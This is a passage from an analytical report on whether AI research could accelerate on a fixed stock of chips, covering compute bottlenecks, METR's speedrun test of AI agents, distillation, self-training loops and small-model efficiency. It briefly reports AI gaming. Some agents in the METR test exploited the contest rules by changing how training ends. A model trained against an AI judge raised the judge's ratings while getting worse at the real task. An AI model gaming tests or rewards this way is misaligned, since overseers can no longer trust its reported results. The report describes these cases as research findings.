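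All these estimates come from years when researchers had more compute every year. Eth and Davidson accept that the added hardware may explain some of the progress, and they lower their range to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of chips. They based this reduction on judgement rather than measurement, and it matters more than any of the estimates because it moves the range from mostly above 1 to both sides of 1. The threshold may also be higher than 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight in research, r has to exceed 2.

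They also list ways to get by with fewer large experiments. Researchers could extrapolate from small training runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might plan experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop each run as soon as the answer is clear. They could also focus on methods that don't need much training, such as better prompts or better software for using a finished model.

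Long training runs are another obstacle, since an AI system can't use a new method that requires retraining until a new model has finished training. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold improvement, for example, they could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

Even without an explosion, they expect a burst of progress. If full automation initially doubles software efficiency in a month and r is only 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before, but five still fit into the first year, for a roughly 30-fold gain. The scenario assumes AI systems that can do all of the research, so it is of little use for predicting what would happen if hardware growth stopped before such systems exist.

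### Are chips really the bottleneck?

In the Forethought note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson answers the objection about complements. He doesn't think estimates from manufacturing tell us much about AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Over longer periods, he argues, companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have, and estimates of ρ move closer to zero. Automated researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks.

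His most interesting reply is that a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can say that only near-frontier experiments count, and those don't need less compute if the frontier keeps moving. Forethought counters that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

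This is good evidence that progress doesn't need a constant supply of near-frontier experiments. The most recent years fit that conclusion less well, at least at OpenAI. Its stock of chips grew rapidly in 2025, while GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore had enough compute to run many more experiments at the scale of its latest model while its models were improving quickly.

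Davidson also finds the ceilings implausibly low. At ρ = −0.4, even trillions of superhuman researchers would make progress less than six times as fast as today, and he thinks they could do much better. (The formula treats labour and compute alike, so it also implies that unlimited compute would speed up today's researchers less than sixfold, which seems low too.) His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. As the earlier table shows, values in that range give similar results until labour has grown enormously, so a shortage of chips might slow an explosion only in its later stages. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year on existing hardware, and puts the chance of one at 10–40%.

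The ceiling argument is mostly intuition, because nobody has seen what trillions of superhuman researchers can do. But Davidson gives convincing reasons to doubt that a value of ρ estimated from factories applies to AI research. That leaves no reliable value for ρ, and the range he prefers is a personal estimate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of improvement, whereas most models in this field assume that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Under that assumption, a large enough group of first-year students would outperform the best scientist at OpenAI. In Tadepalli's model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. Improving efficiency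 alone eventually fails because people still have to do the remaining tasks, and improving capability alone fails because a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

His estimates are 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast algorithms have been getting more efficient, and estimates of that rate in the previous section ranged from threefold to twentyfold a year. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fastest fifth produced one.

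The compute in this model is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. The 49% is therefore the chance that AI labour can replace human labour fast enough for an explosion. The chance of an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is presumably lower.

### How strong is the feedback today?

AI systems already do part of the work in AI research, so it should be possible to check whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

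return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per log unit of efficiency > 1

The first factor is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both are about ln 3 a year in their calculation, so the factor is 1. The third factor is the slope of 6.5. The second would therefore have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

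Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain only roughly. They assume that AI gave no measurable help in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool. By 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey about Claude Mythos Preview reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimated productivity gain is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09). Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold to reach the threshold.

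The fourfold figure is weak evidence because it comes from people's impressions of their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also refers to a different model from the one behind the 16 points. In another survey, by METR, technical workers reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains. A twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' output wouldn't quadruple research, because experiments are part of the effort.

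The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It changes with the two quantities that the earlier sections couldn't pin down:

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Threshold at 6.5 points per log unit | Threshold at 4 points per log unit |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15% | 25% |
| 10× | 7% | 12% |

In one of the four cases, the estimated 9% would be enough to sustain an acceleration. But that case is hard to reconcile with the actual growth of the index, because algorithms alone would then account for all of that growth. So the feedback is probably still too weak, though the margin could be small. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

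Even below the threshold, feedback would reduce the slowdown caused by a halt in hardware growth. Suppose each ECI point raises research effort by 9% and everything else is as in the first table, with β = 1. Algorithms would then become 7.7 times as efficient in three years, instead of 4.3 times. At 4% per point, they would become 5.4 times as efficient. Both estimates are on the high side because they assume that AI assistance keeps raising research effort at the same rate even though experimental compute doesn't grow.

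AI may also speed up only some parts of research. It probably helps most where checking results takes little compute, such as making existing code run faster, and least with new model designs that need large tests. If training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, training would be only twice as efficient even if that step no longer needed any compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the slower-improving part starts to limit overall progress.

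### What AI agents achieve on their own

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure directly how well AI does research without human help, which surveys can't show. It had AI agents (models that can write and run programs by themselves) try to improve on a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each of six models got 32 H100s and up to $10,000 over five days to cover its running costs and experiments. METR compared the gains with the cost of human work, which it estimated at $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

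The comparison gives an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human expert achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human at smaller budgets and less at larger ones. Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero because their reported improvements turned out to be random variation when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the best result, making training about 1.5% faster, about as much as one or two human contributions.

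Gains came cheaply at first, then levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. A shortage of experiments can't explain this, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants. The contest's maintainer called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he also singled out a few good ideas. He would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes exploited the rules, for example by altering how training ends so that it only just reaches the target.

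The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work, which METR estimated from very little data. The horizon of Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120 if a 1% improvement takes $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it takes $10,000. The low overall gain is more reliable. Human contributors had made training more than 30 times faster with work worth roughly $250,000, so another 1.5% is small. The starting record already contained some improvements made by AI, which probably left fewer easy ones to find.

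The study only partly answers whether research could continue if compute stopped growing. It shows that the agents ran out of good ideas on a task where they could run many experiments with little compute. It doesn't show whether better agents could manage with fewer experiments, and it leaves out people working together with AI, which is how most AI-assisted research happens now.

The results may also be out of date. The Decoder, a news site, notes that the test didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Two of the weaknesses METR observed were wasting effort on dead ends and checking work unreliably. Anthropic says Opus 5 does better than Opus 4.8 on both, but this is a developer's description of its own product, and neither METR nor The Decoder gives an expenditure horizon for the newer models.

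## How does distillation move abilities from a large model to a small one?

Developers can improve a model without discovering a better algorithm by using *distillation*, which trains a *student* model on the outputs of a *teacher*, a usually larger model that already has the desired ability. They use distillation to make models that need less compute to run. Such models would be more valuable if hardware stopped growing, because they would leave more of a fixed stock of chips free for other work. It's less clear whether distillation could also produce abilities that no existing model has.

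### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a language model learns only which token came next. A teacher provides more information because it gives every possible next token a probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) call these probabilities *soft targets* in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and give an example from image recognition. A classifier may assign only a tiny chance that a photo of a BMW shows a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of a carrot. The ratios between the small probabilities of wrong answers reflect how the teacher generalises, and the student can learn them.

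A model first calculates a score z for each candidate token and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

The number τ is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so that the small ones have more influence on training. The student then minimises

distillation loss = −τ² × Σ_i p_i × ln q_i

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's, both at the same temperature. A higher temperature also makes each adjustment weaker, and the factor τ² compensates for this. Developers often add the ordinary loss with a small weight, so that the student learns from the correct answers too.

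Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and there are three candidates for the next word. The teacher's scores are 5 for "sofa", 3 for "rug" and 0 for "moon". The student's are 4, 1 and 1.

| Next word | Teacher, τ = 1 | Student, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 87.6% | 90.9% | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| rug | 11.8% | 4.5% | 25.4% | 15.4% |
| moon | 0.6% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 15.4% |

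At a temperature of 2, the distillation loss is 3.34. Its minimum is 3.07, which the student would reach by matching the teacher exactly. The minimum isn't zero because the teacher spreads its probability over several words. If the next word in the text is "sofa", ordinary training makes "rug" and "moon" equally less likely. Distillation makes "rug" more likely and "moon" less likely, so the student learns something about rugs from a sentence that doesn't mention them.

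Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft targets, it made only 74. In another test, they removed every image of a 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it misread only 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test. The large network had also been trained with techniques that prevent memorisation, and the smaller one hadn't, so some of the smaller network's gain came from the large one's better training rather than its size.

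### Learning from the teacher's text

Developers who use somebody else's model often see only the text it writes, not its probabilities, but they can still train a student on that text. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that this has the same goal as training on the probabilities. A teacher that gives "sofa" a probability of 88% will write "sofa" about 88% of the time, so a student that sees enough of the teacher's text can learn its probabilities.

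The text can include a reasoning model's intermediate steps, known as *reasoning traces*. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce 800,000 examples and trained six smaller open models on them. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition for American school students), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

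| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the 7B student did better at mathematics than the 32B model trained without a teacher. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, whose reinforcement learning supplied the skills that the students copied. DeepSeek says that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, including 101,000 for an earlier version called R1-Zero. This figure excludes the pre-training of the model that R1 started from.

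The 1.5B student did far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and clearly worse on the other two tests. Thinking Machines also cites research in which students learned a teacher's style and confidence but not its factual accuracy. A small model can store only a limited number of facts.

The 32B student also saves less compute than its size suggests. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The student uses all of its 32 billion, so it needs much less memory than R1 but nearly as much calculation per token. The 7B student needs about a fifth as much calculation per token as R1.

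### Scoring the student's own answers

A student that has only seen the teacher's text may do badly once it makes a mistake of its own. The teacher rarely makes that mistake, so its text doesn't show how to recover, and one error leads to others. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the answer while the teacher scores each token. The student's penalty for a token is

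ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

If the student gives the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the penalty is slightly negative, which makes the token more likely in future. The average penalty over everything the student writes is called the *reverse KL divergence*, and it is zero when the two models behave identically.

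Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and learning only who won. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like playing with a coach who grades every move. It also takes little compute, because the small model generates all the text and the teacher only scores it. The teacher usually has to divide text into the same tokens as the student, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) notes, because it scores the student's tokens one by one.

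The figures in the table come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), in which Alibaba's Qwen team compared the methods on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on text from teacher models. Pass@64 is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, pass@64 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
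| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a similar model. Its student first reached 60% on the same exam by training on 400,000 examples of teachers' text. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less compute than more training on text would have needed. The estimate is an extrapolation, because nobody ran the longer text training, and it covers only the gain from 60% to 70%. Including the compute used to write the first 400,000 examples and train on them shrinks the saving from 30-fold to about fourfold.

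Thinking Machines calculated the compute needed for a teacher with 32 billion parameters, but it used one with 8 billion, the same size as the student, because the smaller teacher performed slightly better. So a useful teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student if it has had better training.

The teacher's scores become less useful in long tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the quality of the scores declines towards the end of long answers. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) describes a related problem with agents. The teacher scores each token without information about how the task will end, so it may give a high score to a step that looks sensible but doesn't help complete the task. This is a serious limit if the most valuable abilities involve days of work instead of one exam question.

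### When is a teacher worth its compute?

The comparisons above treat the teacher as free. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, included its cost and studied distillation during pre-training. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. With the usual approximations, the total cost is

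FLOP = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as in the Chinchilla law, with S for the student and T for the teacher. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's data, and to train the teacher.

For example, a student with 1 billion parameters might be trained on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher, with 7 billion parameters, on 140 billion tokens. Training the student without distillation would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

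| Case | Total cost per student | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 1× |
| The teacher already exists | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 3.3× |
| The developer trains a teacher for one student | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 13× |
| Ten students share a new teacher and its stored probabilities | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.2× |

Distillation therefore has to beat ordinary training on several times as much data. Busbridge and colleagues found that it never does if the developer has to train a teacher for a single student. Distillation can do better if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that point, the student has so much data that ordinary training brings it just as close to the best performance its size allows.

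A halt in hardware growth would leave many trained models that could serve as teachers, and distillation works best under those conditions. However, the results cover only errors in predicting web text. They are weak evidence about reasoning, where ordinary text contains few examples of the skill and the alternative to a teacher is reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute.

### Why a stronger teacher can make a worse student

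The largest model isn't always the best teacher. In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, the student improved at first as the teacher got better, and then got worse. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. A very good teacher makes distinctions that a small student can't reproduce, and at some point trying to copy them hurts the student more than it helps. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss, and larger students learned best from stronger teachers. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had already proposed that developers could predict the best teacher size from the student's size.

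Li and colleagues found a different kind of failure. They compared two 7-billion-parameter teachers for the 1.5B model distilled from R1. One teacher had learned from the same R1 examples as the student, and the other was that same 7B model after additional reinforcement learning. The first teacher helped little, although it scored much higher than the student, while the second helped a lot. Li and colleagues think this is because the first teacher had learned nothing that the student hadn't already seen.

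In the reverse experiment, they took a 1.5B model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used its own earlier version as the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained. It fell to the same level when it learned from the 7B model, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student. The models were small and the tests covered only mathematics, but the results count against the idea that a developer can keep getting new abilities from the same teachers without first teaching them something new.

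### Combining several teachers

Some of the most advanced developers now use this method to combine specialist models. DeepSeek built its V4 model by first training separate experts in fields such as mathematics and programming, mainly through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how one student then wrote answers in every field and learned from the relevant expert's probabilities. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Xiaomi used a similar method and, by its own account in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), its combined model matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most fields.

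Independent tests suggest that the student gains mostly by recovering what the specialists already knew. *P²-MOPD* (2026) reports scores on medical, legal and financial questions and on following instructions. The student started with an average of 53.9, while the specialists scored 72.0 in their own fields. The basic method raised the student's score to 66.4, and better versions reached about 70, closing roughly nine tenths of the gap. The basic method was also fragile, and with a weaker student, the score on medical questions fell from 44% to 5%.

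Developers may not need distillation for much of this transfer. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) found that merging the parameters of several specialist models closed 67% of the gap between the original model and its teachers. Merging takes almost no compute. The paper also cites a study in which well-tuned training on the teachers' text did as well as on-policy distillation.

More surprisingly, some small students have overtaken their teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters learned logic puzzles from a teacher with 8 billion and scored higher than the teacher's 64.5%. A student with 1.7 billion parameters went from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 in 150 training steps, while reinforcement learning alone reached about 25% in the same number of steps. But a small model that beats a larger one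 at one kind of puzzle is still far behind frontier models.

### How a model can learn from its own best answers

A teacher only has to do better than the student, and for that it doesn't need to be a different model. The same model usually does better if it gets many attempts at a problem and something picks out the correct ones. This makes a loop possible:

1. The model attempts a hard problem many times.
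2. A checker marks each attempt, for example by running the model's program on test cases.
3. The developer keeps the correct attempts and trains the model on them.
4. The improved model moves on to harder problems.

If a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Training the model on the successes can teach it to solve on the first try problems that used to need a long search. It can then search from a better starting point.

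Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, but it updates the model continuously and also uses the failed attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, had no teacher at this stage and no worked solutions written by people. In each of 10,400 steps, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It may have had some indirect help, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used for pre-training contained answers written by OpenAI's models. This later became part of a dispute over copying.

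So the loop can clearly make a model more reliable than it was originally, but it is harder to tell whether it adds abilities that a long search couldn't already reach. In the Qwen experiment, reinforcement learning raised the score for a single attempt by more than 12 points but left pass@64 at 90.0%, while distillation raised pass@64 to 93.3%. This is weak evidence that only a teacher adds new abilities, because the exam has just 30 problems. The rise is a single problem, and the model had only three left to solve.

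The method of updating shows where the limit comes from. R1-Zero's training algorithm gives each attempt a reward and then compares it with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so training makes the correct solutions more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing. The Qwen team discards such questions when training its image-and-text models (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only 0.16% of groups of 16 would include a correct solution.

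A developer can respond by letting the model make more attempts, or by giving it easier problems that gradually prepare it for harder ones. The game-playing program AlphaGo used a related loop of search and training to become stronger than any human player. DeepSeek tried to adapt AlphaGo's tree search to language and failed. A text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek couldn't train a model that judged unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

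### Why the checker matters

The loop reinforces whatever answers the checker accepts, including wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 5% of its attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 50 correct answers and 95 wrong ones. About two thirds of the training examples are then wrong, even though the checker classifies about 90% of the attempts correctly.

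The problem of an imperfect checker gets worse during training, because the model drifts towards errors that the checker misses. When DeepSeek used another AI model to judge how helpful answers were, the judge's ratings kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore relied on fixed rules for mathematics and programming, and used AI judges only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

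Math problems with known answers, formal proofs and programs with good tests are easy to check, but essays, business decisions and most scientific hypotheses are not. Some can be checked only by a real-world experiment. The loop should therefore improve the best models much faster in fields where answers are easy to check.

Distillation from a separate teacher doesn't have this restriction. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages of ordinary text and the teacher scores the continuations, so nobody needs to know the right answer. But the student can learn only abilities the teacher already has. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5 with both teachers' scores and a reward for correct results. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), adding the reward frees the student from the limits of any single teacher.

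### Which chips the loop uses

Most of the computation is inference, even though generating a token takes only a third as much computation as training on it. If a developer generates 64 attempts and trains on the one that succeeds, generation accounts for 96% of the computation. If it generates 16 and trains on two, the share is 73%. Training on the failed attempts too lowers the share, but generation can still take most of the time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), having three models score the student's answers instead of one made each training step only 20% longer, because generating those answers took up most of the step.

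This process suits a fixed stock of chips fairly well. The attempts don't depend on each other, so older chips or distant data centres could generate them and send back only the text. The process has also used little compute by the standards of the largest developers. An H800 calculates about as fast as an H100, so R1-Zero's 101,000 H800-hours equal less than four minutes of work for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Today's reinforcement learning runs are much larger.

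### What could distillation add without larger teachers?

If training runs stopped growing, developers would first use distillation to move today's best abilities into smaller models. This would lower costs for several years without making the best model any better. It would also help indirectly, because smaller models can make more attempts with the same compute. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, and a student that uses a fifth of the compute per attempt solves it in 3%. In 20 attempts, the large model would succeed at least once 64% of the time. With the same compute, the student could make 100 attempts and succeed at least once 95% of the time, so it would be the better choice if a good checker were available to identify correct answers.

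Developers could also keep training specialists and merging them into a single model about as good as the best specialist in each field. That would be progress for users who want one system for everything, but new abilities would still have to come from the reinforcement learning that produces the specialists.

That leaves the loop of search, checking and training as the main way to improve the most capable models. It would probably continue to work for some time in mathematics and programming. But each success takes more attempts as the remaining problems get harder, and with constant compute only better algorithms could make the extra attempts possible. DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion from its own experiments, writing that progress beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning".

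Estimates such as Ho's tenfold a year cover the whole training process, so they already include the gains from distillation and reinforcement learning.

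## Would a fixed stock of chips make models smaller, and what would be lost?

Developers can already move many abilities into smaller models. A fixed stock of chips would push them to do less calculation per token, but it would give them little reason to cut the total number of parameters, which limits how many facts a model can remember.

### Would a shortage favour small models?

A model uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token it reads or writes. So if customers want twice as many tokens from a fixed number of chips, the developer has to halve the average size of its models, run them more efficiently or turn some customers away. Demand for tokens already appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

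But a shortage doesn't favour small models by itself, because it makes chip time more valuable for training and inference alike. The cheapest size for a given number of tokens stays the same. The best size depends on how many tokens a model serves in its lifetime compared with how many it trained on. That ratio would probably rise if hardware stopped growing, because training runs would level off after a year or two while demand kept growing. Developers might also replace their models less often and so use each one for longer.

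A halt could also make models larger at first. If a developer used its spare chips for one very large run, the Chinchilla balance would favor a larger model. Developers also have a reason to build large models because a small one leaves much of a chip's memory empty. Epoch AI reports that memory makes up nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, and a developer that can't buy more chips will want to use all the memory it has.

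Erdil (2024) expected better hardware to make the best model size grow (*Frontier language models have become much smaller*). He argued that if two models have the same inference budget, the larger one gains more as the budget rises. A halt in hardware growth would remove most of this pressure towards larger models.

### Training a small model for longer

The Chinchilla balance minimises training compute and ignores the compute for running the finished model. A developer that expects many users can use less compute overall by *overtraining*, which means training a smaller model on more data than the balance implies. Training then takes more compute, but each token served afterwards takes less.

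Under the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, limited size adds 0.0815 to the loss of a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and limited data adds 0.0752. Halving the model's size raises the part due to size to 0.1037. To keep the same total, the part due to data has to fall to 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion tokens. The smaller model then needs 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train instead of 5.9 × 10²³, or 30% more. It saves 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on each token it serves, so it makes up the difference after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

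The table repeats the calculation for models of other sizes with the same loss. The last column adds the compute for serving 17 trillion tokens. At that volume, inference for the 70-billion-parameter model takes four times as much compute as training. OpenAI also spent four times as much on inference as on final training runs in 2024.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens served to break even | Training plus 17 trillion tokens served |
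|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | – | 1× |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.06× | 0.9 trillion | 0.78× |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3× | 2.5 trillion | 0.66× |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 2.0× | 6.5 trillion | 0.68× |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 5.2× | 24 trillion | 1.24× |

The model with 35 billion parameters uses a third less total compute than the original, but the one with 17.5 billion uses more. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, no amount of training text would let a model match the original, because the loss from its limited size alone exceeds the original's entire reducible loss.

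A popular model breaks even quickly. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) puts token demand at about 15 billion a minute in March 2026, without saying which services this covers. A model that served just 1% of that would reach 2.5 trillion tokens in 12 days. Developers therefore already overtrain models while hardware is still growing. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter version, that is over 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla ratio. After a halt, developers would therefore gain less from overtraining than the table suggests.

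*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) works out the same trade-off with the original constants. A developer that wants the quality of a balanced 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens can use 28% less total compute by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times the data. At 100 billion tokens served, the best choice is almost the same as the Chinchilla one.

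Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters to see whether small models eventually stop learning. The smallest, with 150 million parameters, was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. They take this as evidence against a critical size below which a model can't match a larger one. But the Chinchilla formula implies that such a size exists, because under it a small model's loss can keep falling forever without reaching a larger model's.

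The usual formula also overestimated the value of additional data when the team fitted it only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. The 35-billion-parameter model in the table trains on 104 tokens per parameter, so its figures are fairly reliable. The 17.5-billion-parameter model would need almost 1,700 according to the formula, and probably more in practice. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem. The Chinchilla law's predictions were off by 12–13%, while a law designed to account for inference was off by less than 1%, as long as the fit included overtrained models.

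### How quickly have small models improved?

Overtraining is one of several reasons small models have become much better. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure the overall trend. It defines a model's *capability density* as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. If an 8-billion-parameter model performs as well as a 32-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 4.

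Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. People often quote a later figure of 3.5 months, or 11-fold growth a year. At that pace, a 7-billion-parameter model would match a 70-billion-parameter one released less than a year earlier. In the best-known example, the size of the smallest model to score above 60% on the MMLU exam fell from 540 billion parameters in 2022 to 3.8 billion in 2024, according to Scientific American. This 142-fold reduction in two years means a halving every 3.4 months, which fits the trend well.

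Small models also reach ordinary users quickly. Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip costing under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

This trend can't continue for long. If density kept doubling every 3.5 months, a model with 1 million parameters would match today's trillion-parameter models in under six years. According to the paper, nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately, so it relies on relative scores from widely used benchmarks.

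How much models of a given size appear to improve depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li estimated how much open models of the same size have improved each month on different tests. His own test has 1,400 factual questions, ranging from capital cities to the fields obscure researchers work in.

| Test | What it mostly measures | Gain per month at constant size |
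|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.58 points |
| Bojie Li's questions | Facts | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | Facts | 0.03 points |

Models of a given size gained about 24 points a year on the reasoning test but barely improved on the two factual tests. Developers reported these scores themselves, for 10 to 30 models per published test, but the difference is too large for that to explain. The same reasoning ability can fit into fewer parameters, but storing the same facts apparently still takes as many parameters as before.

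Public benchmarks may exaggerate the progress in reasoning too. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models of all sizes with the best closed ones. The open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't practise on.

It's also unclear how much of the progress would continue if hardware stopped growing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that most of the gain in inference efficiency comes from distilling ever-better frontier models into their "mini" versions. If that's right, small models would improve more slowly once there were no better models to distill.

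### Flagship models shrank, then grew again

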